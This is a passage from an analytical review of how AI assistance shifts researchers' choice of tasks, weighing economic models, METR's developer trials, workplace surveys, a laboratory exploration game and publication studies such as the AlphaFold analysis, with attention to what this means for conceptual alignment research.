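Progress also falls below its old level only if the two kinds of work are fairly strong complements. With the researcher's choices unchanged, the elasticity of substitution between them in producing progress must be less than about 0.7. Some economists make a similar assumption about research in general. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Jones and Tonetti found that automation speeds up economic growth less when the elasticity between tasks is below 1, because the tasks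 that improve slowly hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues found that growth could still accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. People disagree about whether alignment needs conceptual and empirical work in these proportions.

The example assumes that AI doesn't speed up conceptual work. Africa guessed that AI would roughly double the speed of formalisation. If an analysis took 5 hours instead of 10, progress would nearly double even if researchers tried to maximise their paper count. It could still have tripled if they had divided their hours differently. Researchers would be losing part of a large gain, which is less alarming than a decline.

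Finally, one researcher represents the whole field in the model, whereas in practice people specialise and use one another's results. If one researcher in eight worked only on conceptual questions and shared the answers with everyone, progress would return to its old level. If half did so, progress would be close to the best possible. The loss therefore depends on how many people leave conceptual work, and a few who stay can prevent much of it.

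METR's simpler model has also drawn criticism. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected to its assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that give the value of each mix of tasks. METR's economists conceded that they had simplified, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. That defence does not cover the figure of 0.64, which comes from one formula and five chosen numbers. More generally, progress can fall when researchers treat two kinds of work as more interchangeable than they are.

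### Gans's models of research ambition

The forty-hour example takes the researcher's aims as given. *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2025), instead derives her choice of question from how other people use her results. It extends a model by the economists Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, in which questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Scientists know the answers at some points, and uncertainty about a question grows with its distance from them. A scientist chooses how far beyond the known points to work, and her reward is how much her discovery improves the decisions of people such as doctors.

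In the June 2025 version of the paper, those decision-makers have the AI. If scientists know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, the AI may be able to predict its effect at 30 mg, but it cannot do so at 100 mg. Gans simplifies this by giving the AI a range. If two known points are no farther apart than that range, the AI answers every question between them perfectly, and otherwise it does not help.

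Without AI, a discovery at distance d beyond what is known is worth d − d²/(6q), where q is how much uncertainty decision-makers will accept before they decline to act. The subtracted term reflects the remaining doubt about the questions in between. If AI can answer those questions, that doubt disappears and the discovery is worth the full d.

Suppose that research costs almost nothing and q is 10. Without AI the scientist does best at a distance of 30, where a discovery is worth 30 − 900/60 = 15. Her choice then depends on the range of the AI:

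- With a range of 10, she could earn only 10 by staying within it, so she ignores the AI and still works at 30.
- With a range of 20, she can earn 20 by staying within it, so she gives up some novelty and works at 20.
- With a range of 40, she can earn 40, so she works farther out than she would have without AI.

Limited AI therefore doesn't change which questions scientists choose, moderately capable AI draws them back towards existing knowledge, and only AI with a long range leads them to more novel questions. Gans calls the move back towards existing knowledge "working to the AI". It happens only if research costs are low enough. When costs are higher, scientists go straight from ignoring the AI to choosing more novel questions as its range grows.

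Gans regards this retreat as an efficiency gain, because the less novel discovery leads to better decisions once people combine it with AI. His welfare analysis qualifies this. The scientist in his model counts only the immediate value of her discovery, while a planner for society also counts how it helps later scientists. The planner therefore needs a more capable AI than the scientist does before switching to questions within the AI's range. Between these two thresholds, the scientist has already retreated while the planner would still choose the more distant question. Once the AI reaches the higher threshold, both choose the same distance.

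Private and collective aims diverge here too, but for a different reason than in the forty-hour example. Gans's scientist cares about the usefulness of her work, not her publication count, but she does not look far enough ahead. Gans concludes that funders should be more willing to support very novel projects when capable AI is available. If a discovery is up to twice the AI's range from existing knowledge, one more result in the middle would let the AI fill the whole gap.

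This version of the model fits an agent that runs experiments poorly, because such an agent helps the scientist. A later abstract of the same paper adds an AI that lowers scientists' own costs within established areas. Gans finds that this AI predictably encourages them to consolidate existing knowledge. This case is closer to that of a safety researcher using an agent.

Ryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, summarises further results from the December 2025 revision. In one, the AI's range grows only when scientists make discoveries beyond it, because those discoveries supply the new training data. If everyone works at the edge of the range, it stops growing, and scientists have no reason to leave. By the equation Ryu reproduces, the range would shrink, since it also decays at a fixed rate. In another result, two competing scientists may split up, with one working at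 the edge of the AI's range and the other far beyond it, so competition preserves some distant research.

Novel work is not always better in these models. In the current version of *Growth in AI Knowledge*, a companion paper by Gans, AI with a modest range encourages incremental research, which raises economic growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a long range encourages exploration that spreads knowledge more thinly, which can slow growth.

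Bazzichi and colleagues find a different pattern when they add competition between firms. In their model, firms innovate by combining ideas, and combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but pay more. AI helps most with distant combinations. It also helps rivals, so each innovation earns monopoly profits for a shorter time before someone replaces it. Under certain conditions, firms combine more distant ideas in the early stages of automation, but return to nearby ones past a threshold. Growth may still rise because innovations come more often. In Gans's model, by contrast, scientists become more ambitious when AI is very capable. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

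Two features of Gans's models limit what they imply for alignment. First, he measures novelty by distance from known answers, which does not separate conceptual from empirical research. A sweep on an entirely new kind of model may be farther from existing knowledge than a small repair to an existing definition. Second, he assumes that AI cannot reach beyond what people already know, which was easier to accept in mid-2025 than after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. If this assumption fails in a field, AI may encourage ambitious work there sooner than his model implies.

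### How sensible choices crowd a field

A good definition of "deceptive" would benefit everyone who measures deception, but the person who writes it gets credit for one paper. Suppose a hiring committee counted every finished project equally. In the forty-hour example, a researcher with AI could complete twenty sweeps or four analyses. If she kept to the analyses for the good of the field, she would have a fifth as many projects as competitors who ran sweeps, and in a field of a hundred people she would add little to the total amount of conceptual work. Each researcher can reason this way, even if all of them would prefer a field with more conceptual work.

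*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* refers to a "production-progress paradox", in which publications multiply while progress stays constant or slows. It cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's argument that AI can add to the burden on science by generating more hypotheses than anyone has the resources to test.

When AI makes work easier, it can also weaken a researcher's judgement about what to pursue. In *reflections on vibe researching*, Gans describes a year in which he used AI from the start of each project and tried to finish papers as fast as possible. Before AI, difficulties had forced him to ask whether an idea was worth continuing. With AI he met fewer of them, so he completed more weak ideas, including papers on waiting at the airport and on leaving a theatre. He also added long extensions to better papers because they were now easy to write. He recognised the problem only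 when referees pointed it out, and he now plans to leave every paper for at least a month before releasing it.

His case also shows how the problem might correct itself. Referees rejected or discounted work that had become easy to produce, and he expects research in economics and related fields to rely more on scarce human judgement, while the number of papers shows little lasting rise. If editors and hiring committees in AI safety came to value the twentieth sweep much less than the first, researchers would have less reason to run sweeps instead of analyses. This correction depends on how quickly reviewers adjust and whether they can tell a useful experiment from a redundant one.

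Funding may reinforce the effects of credit. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that once large AI systems become the main way of producing science, research outside their agenda will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. A young researcher could then have good reason to avoid conceptual problems even if she thinks they matter most. The essay argues for this mechanism but gives no data on careers or grants.

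Researchers who use the same tools may also converge on the same problems without pressure from employers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that developers optimise AI systems with numerical signals such as losses and rewards, which pushes projects towards problems that people can quantify. In battery research, for instance, a system may optimise its chosen target, such as how well a material conducts ions, while manufacturability and environmental impact receive less attention. In alignment, researchers can measure how often a model gives flattering answers, but defining deception is conceptual work that doesn't produce a number to optimise.

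AI tools may influence the choice of question more directly. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) says that the range of questions narrows if every researcher asks the same system what to pursue, though more capable systems might compensate, for example by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. The paper recommends that a named researcher be responsible for each question a team pursues and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals.

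*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when shared advice does harm. Communities of 100 simulated researchers, or research teams, searched for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do their research. The value of one decision could depend on others. AI could help with ten of the decisions, such as those about data analysis, but not with the other ten. In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful colleague, try a change of her own or consult the AI. In the basic version, the AI gave everyone who consulted it the current best performer's choices for the ten decisions it could help with, and ignored how they had made the other ten.

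This AI reduced the diversity of strategies by 25 per cent on average. Its effect on results depended on how separate the ten AI-suited decisions were from the other ten. When at least 80 per cent of the dependencies were between decisions in the same group of ten, light to moderate use of AI improved the community's final results. At 70 per cent or less, AI had negligible benefits at best, and heavy use did harm. Even on more separable problems, communities with broad expertise often gained early but ended up worse off, because everyone settled too soon on a decent solution.

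In alignment, sweeps are probably hard to separate from definitions, because the definition determines what a sweep should measure. If so, alignment resembles the cases in which uniform advice did not help. However, the model is abstract, and no one has measured the corresponding strengths of dependency in safety research.

When the AI gave better advice, recommending the best single change for each researcher given her other decisions, it improved results on a wider range of problems and kept strategies diverse when researchers used it sparingly. The gains were much larger when researchers focused their own exploration on the ten decisions the AI could not help with, as the researcher in the forty-hour example does when s is 0.5.

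## Experiments and surveys on people who change tasks when they have AI

Theory doesn't settle whether researchers with AI move towards the work it speeds up or away from it, so the question has to be answered by observing people. The closest evidence comes from trials with software developers and office workers, surveys of technical staff and social scientists, and a laboratory game about exploration. None of these studies examines safety research separately.

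### How METR's developers chose their tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They recorded their own time, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

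The developers completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but issues took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

Earlier field studies measured output, such as lines of code or pull requests, and found increases of 14 to 51 per cent. But a developer with AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or split one change into several pull requests, which would raise the count without any more work getting done. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip. Fixing the list also hides most reallocation, because the coin flip can change how a developer does a task but not which tasks are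 on the list.

In early 2025 this probably made little difference. One developer told METR that "there's nothing I did for this that I wouldn't have done otherwise". The developers' task lists still weren't a fair sample of their work, because METR asked them to split anything longer than about two hours, and the lists left out activities such as design discussions and reviewing other people's code.

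The list of tasks that developers submit to a trial matters much more when AI saves a lot of time. A developer in METR's second trial admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If a coin flip decides whether she can use AI, such an issue takes eleven hours on average, so a developer who counts only her hours should list it if it is worth at least eleven hours of work to her. Before AI, she would have done it only if it was worth twenty, and with AI always available she would do it if it was worth two. The trial therefore includes some tasks she would not have done before AI and leaves out many that she would do now, so it doesn't measure the speedup on either her old mix of tasks or her new one. Hourly pay makes the slow tasks easier to accept, but it did not stop this developer from avoiding them. METR has since acknowledged that the tasks in its trials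 plausibly fall somewhere between the two mixes.

### Why METR called its second trial unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The design was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February:

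| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that developers finished sooner with AI. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either a large speedup or a slight slowdown. METR called the later results an unreliable signal of the current effect of AI, mostly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

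Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take two hours each with or without AI, and AI cuts the other three from twenty hours each to two. If she submits only the seven to a trial, it will show no speedup. But all ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and would have taken 74 without it, a new-task speedup of 3.7. The value she gains from AI may be much smaller than that if the three withheld tasks are Cadillac tasks.

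METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. This is convincing for speed, but whether it holds for value depends on what the withheld tasks were worth, and METR has no data on that. The lower pay also contributed to the selection, so developers' reluctance only partly reflects how useful they find AI.

Some developers told METR that they attempted different types of tasks when using agents, choosing work that suited AI. METR does not report how many developers said this or how many hours they moved to different tasks.

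### Assigning AI to people instead of tasks

Evaluators can instead randomly choose which people get AI for all their work. Participants then have no reason to withhold tasks, and evaluators can compare how people with and without AI spend their time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a trial of this kind with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into software for email, documents and meetings.

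*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared workers with and without access to Copilot over six months. Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email because of it, a fall of 31 per cent. Their time in meetings did not change, and they produced slightly more documents, though that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that workers had not changed the kind of work they did or taken on new responsibilities.

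This is weaker evidence against reallocation than it sounds, because Dillon and colleagues could see how long people spent in each application but not the content of their work. A switch from writing weekly summaries to writing market analyses would not have appeared in the data. The tool was also an early assistant, not an agent, and the typical worker had only one close colleague who also had it.

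*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer change among open-source developers. GitHub, a website where developers share code, gave those who passed an eligibility threshold free access to its AI coding assistant, also called Copilot. The study used the threshold to compare similar developers with and without access. Those with access shifted from project management towards coding, worked more on their own and explored more. According to *Beyond Productivity*, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, coding's share of their tasks rose by 12 per cent and the share of managerial tasks fell by 25 per cent.

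These figures are shares of tasks, not hours. METR's engineer, for example, reduced the share of documents among her tasks by a third without changing how she divided her hours. The developers' shift is good evidence that AI changes the mix of work people produce, but it does not show that they neglected project management to write more code.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
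| Evaluator sets the tasks and times people with and without AI | Speedup on those tasks | All reallocation, because everyone does the same work |
| People list tasks, and a coin flip decides on AI for each one | Speedup on a mix between the old one and the new one | Tasks that people decline to list, and hours they move between kinds of work |
| A coin flip decides on AI for each person, for months | Differences in what people work on, if the records distinguish kinds of work | Small shifts, unless many people take part, and people who refuse to work without AI |

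METR is considering the design in the last row, but expects it to lead more people to refuse and to be worse at detecting effects. Developers who will not give up AI for half their tasks are even less likely to give it up for all of them, and comparisons between people are noisier than comparisons between one person's tasks.

### Work that people say they would not have done

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, larger versions of existing projects, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to a problem.

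The 27 per cent is approximate because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered five answer bands, each 20 percentage points wide. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 16 per cent of all their work was new.

Anthropic asked respondents about work that nobody would have done without Claude, but not about what they had stopped doing to make room for it. Respondents said they spent slightly less time on almost every type of task they used Claude for, while producing more output. Anthropic could not tell whether the saved time went to other engineering, to checking Claude's output or to something else.

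The study covers safety researchers only briefly. In August 2025, front-end development (building the visual parts of software) made up a larger share of Claude Code work for the company's Alignment & Safety team than for any other team, though still only 7.5 per cent. The team often used it to visualise data. One would expect people to build more visualisations when AI makes them easy, but the figure doesn't show how many the team would have built anyway. Across the company, people reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning, and interviewees consistently kept high-level thinking for themselves.

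Anthropic warns that people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The respondents all worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones they used.

Other surveys find different amounts of new work, partly because they ask different questions. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a review in which participants judged whether they could have completed their part of a task without AI, given the same scope, quality requirements and resources. They said no for 151 of 455 tasks (33 per cent), which came from 27 of the 56 participants. This question would miss Cadillac tasks, which people could have done without AI. Even in the 151 tasks that depended on AI, people usually chose the final goal (144 tasks).

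The share of people who report new tasks can be much smaller among ordinary workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites a Danish study in which about 8 per cent of chatbot users said that AI had given them entirely new tasks, rising to 17 per cent where employers promoted its use. The users mostly spent the time they saved on other work, not leisure. By contrast, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the highest-paid and lowest-paid Claude users reported the largest productivity gains, and that these gains came most often from doing new tasks. However, all the respondents already used Claude.

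### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

METR had expected speed to exceed value because of Cadillac tasks. Its example is an academic who spends four hours of her week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, her other work would still have taken 36 hours without AI, but the website would have taken 120, so her week's work would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. METR was surprised that the reported gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

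However, a gap of this size does not show that people have changed how they divide their time between tasks. In the forty-hour example with an elasticity of 1, the researcher has a new-task speedup of 3 and a value gain of 2.24, but she still divides her time equally between sweeps and analyses. METR asked respondents how they divided their working time but has not fully analysed the answers. It hopes to survey the same people again, which could show whether that division is changing.

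Respondents may have overstated their gains. METR examined the seven who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another respondent's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased quantity more than value.

METR's own staff, the subgroup closest to safety research, reported the smallest value gains. METR thinks the most likely reason is that they knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It also suggests that its staff may do different work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. The last possibility would matter a great deal for how AI changes what safety researchers work on, but the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

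METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. The results describe the respondents, who may have unusually strong views on AI or unusual experience with it, rather than technical workers in general.

### Social scientists who use coding agents

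Academic researchers are a closer match to safety researchers in that they usually choose their own projects. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81 per cent had used AI in their research, only 20 per cent used coding agents regularly. Regular use was 39 per cent among economists but 6 per cent or less in public health, education and communication.

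Over the previous six months, researchers who used agents had started about 10 per cent more empirical projects and posted about 75 per cent more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. There was no evidence that they had submitted more papers to journals. Perhaps agents help people start projects more than they help them finish, or perhaps the papers had not yet had time to reach journals. Productive researchers may also have been quicker to adopt agents.

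Anthropic counted projects in its survey but did not record their topics, so the survey cannot show whether agents drew anyone towards questions that are easier to analyse with code. The survey is the first stage of a randomised trial that gives some researchers access to Claude Code. Anthropic plans to examine the content of the work as well as the quantity, and the trial may be the first good test of whether AI changes what researchers work on.

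### The streetlight experiment

If people do move towards work with a dependable payoff, the group as a whole can end up worse off. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, using a laboratory game that did not involve AI. The title refers to the story of someone who searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

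In December 2024, 180 participants, recruited mainly from students in Vienna, played online in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60 per cent probability), a ruby (20 per cent) or a diamond (20 per cent). Players took turns to choose a mountain and could see which ones others had picked. Once everyone had chosen, they saw what the group had found and chose again from the same mountains. Players who chose the same mountain each earned the full value of its gem. In some rounds the researchers revealed the gem in one mountain at the start.

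Revealing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5 per cent compared with revealing nothing. It also reduced the share of unknown mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points and, in rounds that contained a diamond, made groups 56 per cent less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, and revealing a diamond helped.

For example, in one of the sets of values the researchers used, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. An unknown mountain is worth 4 on average, so a player who explores instead of taking the ruby gives up 2. She has a one-in-five chance of finding a diamond, which would be worth 5 more than the ruby in the second turn, so her expected gain is only 1 and she does better to take the ruby. But all five players could use the diamond, so the group's expected gain from her exploring is 5, which is more than the 2 she gives up.

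The 5 per cent loss in earnings is small compared with the fall in discoveries. Researchers who measured only their field's total output might therefore hardly notice that it was making far fewer breakthroughs.

Competition reduced the effect of revealing a ruby. When a mountain paid nothing after more than three players had chosen it, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, but still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only one player could profit from each mountain, revealing a ruby had no significant effect on any outcome. Hoelzemann and colleagues think science is closer to the version without competition, since follow-up projects get about 79 per cent as many citations as similar projects that were first.

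The game revealed the value of an option but, unlike AI assistance, did not make it quicker to pursue. The paper's study of genetics research is a closer comparison, because scientists can study some human genes more cheaply when mice have them too, and this affected which genes they examined first. When early work on a disease had found a moderately promising gene, scientists were 16 percentage points less likely to go on to make a major breakthrough than when it had found only weak candidates. Breakthroughs were delayed by an average of 2.8 years. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its result is more persuasive because the game and the genetic data agree.

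### A trial for safety researchers

A trial of whether AI changes which problems safety researchers work on would need to assign AI to individual people or, preferably, to whole teams, because colleagues share code and results. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, so the comparison group could keep a chatbot or an older agent while the other group gets the newest agent. More people would be willing to join such a trial, but it would measure the effect of having better AI instead of the effect of having AI.

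Before being assigned to a group, each researcher would list the projects she would pursue with the newest agent and those she would pursue without it, as Cunningham suggests. For at least the next six months, she would record how many hours she spends on empirical and conceptual work. Reviewers who don't know her group would check this classification by reading what she produced. An evaluator could also time a sample of tasks from both lists, with and without the agent, to estimate the old-task and new-task speedups.

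The number of people needed is a serious obstacle. Suppose the share of time that researchers spend on conceptual work has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A trial that assigned AI to individuals would then need about 63 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point fall at the 5 per cent significance level. Recording everyone's hours beforehand would reduce this to about 32 if the earlier and later shares had a correlation of 0.7. Detecting a 5-point fall would require four times as many people, and assigning whole teams instead of individuals would raise the numbers further.

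Cunningham also suggests artificial delays, which need fewer participants because each researcher is compared with herself. An evaluator could slow the agent in randomly chosen weeks, or require a few minutes of tedious puzzles before each use, and record which tasks researchers drop. If they drop sweeps but keep proofs, the sweeps were probably worth little to them. The method works best for short tasks, because one slow week is unlikely to make a researcher abandon a year-long agenda.

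The value of the research would be the hardest thing to measure. A panel that did not know which group had the newer agent could compare the two groups' work. It might judge a new evaluation or a replication well, but it would be much less reliable on conceptual research. The trial could therefore show with some confidence that researchers had moved their hours to different problems, but leave more doubt about how much the field had lost or gained.

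## Publication records of how AI has changed what scientists study

Publication records have some advantages over trials. They cover millions of scientists over decades, nobody has to agree to work without AI, and they show what people chose to study as well as how much they produced. But scientists decided for themselves whether to use AI, so differences between users and non-users may have other causes. Gans's models left open whether AI draws scientists towards what is already known or away from it, and the records contain examples of both.

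### Narrower topics among scientists who use AI

The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. To test the model, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, with three experts judging each paper. Against these labels the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model flagged. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

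Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates that place papers on similar subjects close together. In each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the centre of each group and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. Equal samples matter because a larger sample usually includes a more distant paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers.

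Hao and colleagues describe this as a shrinking of the range of topics scientists study. But they compared AI papers with other papers in the same fields, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so they could hardly have reduced the overall range unless their authors would otherwise have worked on topics unusually distant from those of other scientists.

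The measure also depends on the single farthest paper in each sample. This is a smaller concern because AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics by a measure that uses the whole sample. It is harder to rule out the effect of shared vocabulary among papers that use the same method. Two abstracts that both describe training a neural network may be measured as close together even if one is about tumours and the other about earthquakes.

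The other main result is that researchers who cite the same AI paper build less on one another's work. For each original paper, Hao and colleagues counted how often the later papers that cited it also cited each other. Ten papers that cite the same work can form 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, the engagement is 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower around AI papers than around others. Researchers cited the same popular result without taking much notice of each other's work, a pattern that Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds". Some probably duplicated each other's work without knowing it.

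The papers that cited AI papers nonetheless covered a range about 3.5 per cent wider than the papers that cited other work. The narrowness comes from AI papers clustering on certain topics. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for this clustering and found that how popular, highly cited or well funded a topic was had almost nothing to do with it, but the amount of data the topic already had seemed to matter.

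These findings are correlations. A laboratory with plenty of data, money and staff is more likely to adopt AI, and would probably publish more than its rivals even without it. The advantages persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but publication records contain little information about a person's ambition or access to data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The narrowing of topics is also hard to attribute to AI, because scientists who already worked on data-rich topics had the most reason to adopt it. If they adopted it and kept their old topics, AI papers would still cluster where data is plentiful, even though no one had changed what they worked on.

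Most of the period the study covers belongs to older machine learning, in which a scientist trains a program to classify images or predict a measurement, rather than to the agents that safety researchers use. Hao and colleagues treat the years since 2023 as a separate era of generative AI and call their analysis of it preliminary. They acknowledge that their method misses AI use that authors do not mention. A chemist who has an agent write all her analysis code will rarely say so in the abstract, so she would count as a non-user. The study also leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves, and much of alignment research belongs to computer science.

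Papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still all be about the same few subjects, so the narrowing is compatible with evidence that AI papers are more original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed more than a million publications from 2004 to 2024. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with citations. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best at joining ideas that rarely appear together. Papers that adapted an AI model to a particular problem did better at introducing new concepts, which the study detected through new phrases. Part of the AI papers' lead may come from the many citations they attract anyway, and this result is also a correlation.

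Ding and colleagues also cite research on grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, which found that proposals written with AI help were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. This use of AI is closer to how safety researchers use language models than most of the uses in the record that Hao and colleagues studied.

### AlphaFold and proteins without a known structure

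A tool's effect on research is easier to identify when the tool arrives suddenly and helps some topics more than others. Hill and Stein (2026) studied such a case in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The tool was AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists want to know a protein's structure because it helps explain what the protein does and how a drug might attach to it. Finding a structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2's accuracy had already surprised the field when DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021. Within a year, it had released more than 200 million.

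Hill and Stein counted the experimental protein structures that researchers deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the period rested on data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. They also did not move much towards proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions are uncertain, although Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

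Experimenters may have carried on for several reasons. AlphaFold misplaces some parts of a protein even when its confidence is very high. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas biologists often need to know the shape it takes when a drug or another protein is attached. A less flattering possibility is that highly trained experimenters, many with permanent jobs, prefer to keep doing what they are good at.

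Experimenters did use AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their own work. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was less than ten points, because they could start from a predicted structure instead.

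The clearest change in topics came among other biologists, who use structures but do not determine them. Hill and Stein studied about 547,000 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the main papers about it. Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in SwissProt had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, which added little for those proteins but supplied the first structures for the rest. Hill and Stein therefore compared the growth of research on the two groups, excluding papers that reported structures.

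Suppose that papers on the solved proteins grew by 10 per cent after 2021 and papers on the unsolved ones by 34 per cent. The 10 per cent reflects whatever affected protein research in general, such as funding or the pandemic. The unsolved proteins therefore gained 22 per cent relative to the solved ones (1.34 / 1.10 = 1.22), which the method attributes to AlphaFold. Hill and Stein actually estimated an average effect of 16 to 25 per cent, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins, and an effect of 35 to 40 per cent by 2024.

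This reading requires that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. Nobody can observe that directly, but several checks support it:

- Research on the two groups grew at similar rates from 2017 to 2020, and they diverged only after the release.
- By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones.
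- The effect fell to between 7 and 17 per cent, but did not vanish, when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a loosely similar one had a structure.

They also compared short, unsolved proteins on either side of a length cutoff, because DeepMind published no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Research grew much faster on those just long enough to receive a prediction. The estimate is very imprecise, ranging from about 2 to 200 times for 2024, so only its direction is informative.

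An AI prediction can help researchers investigate an open question. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody had known. The team then guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and confirmed this with experiments.

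The shift was modest. The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, but there were so few of them that the two groups must have had roughly the same number of papers in total. If the overall number of papers had stayed the same, a 22 per cent relative gain would have raised the unsolved proteins' share from about 50 to 55 per cent. Hill and Stein's method measures this change in shares, not how much research AlphaFold added in total.

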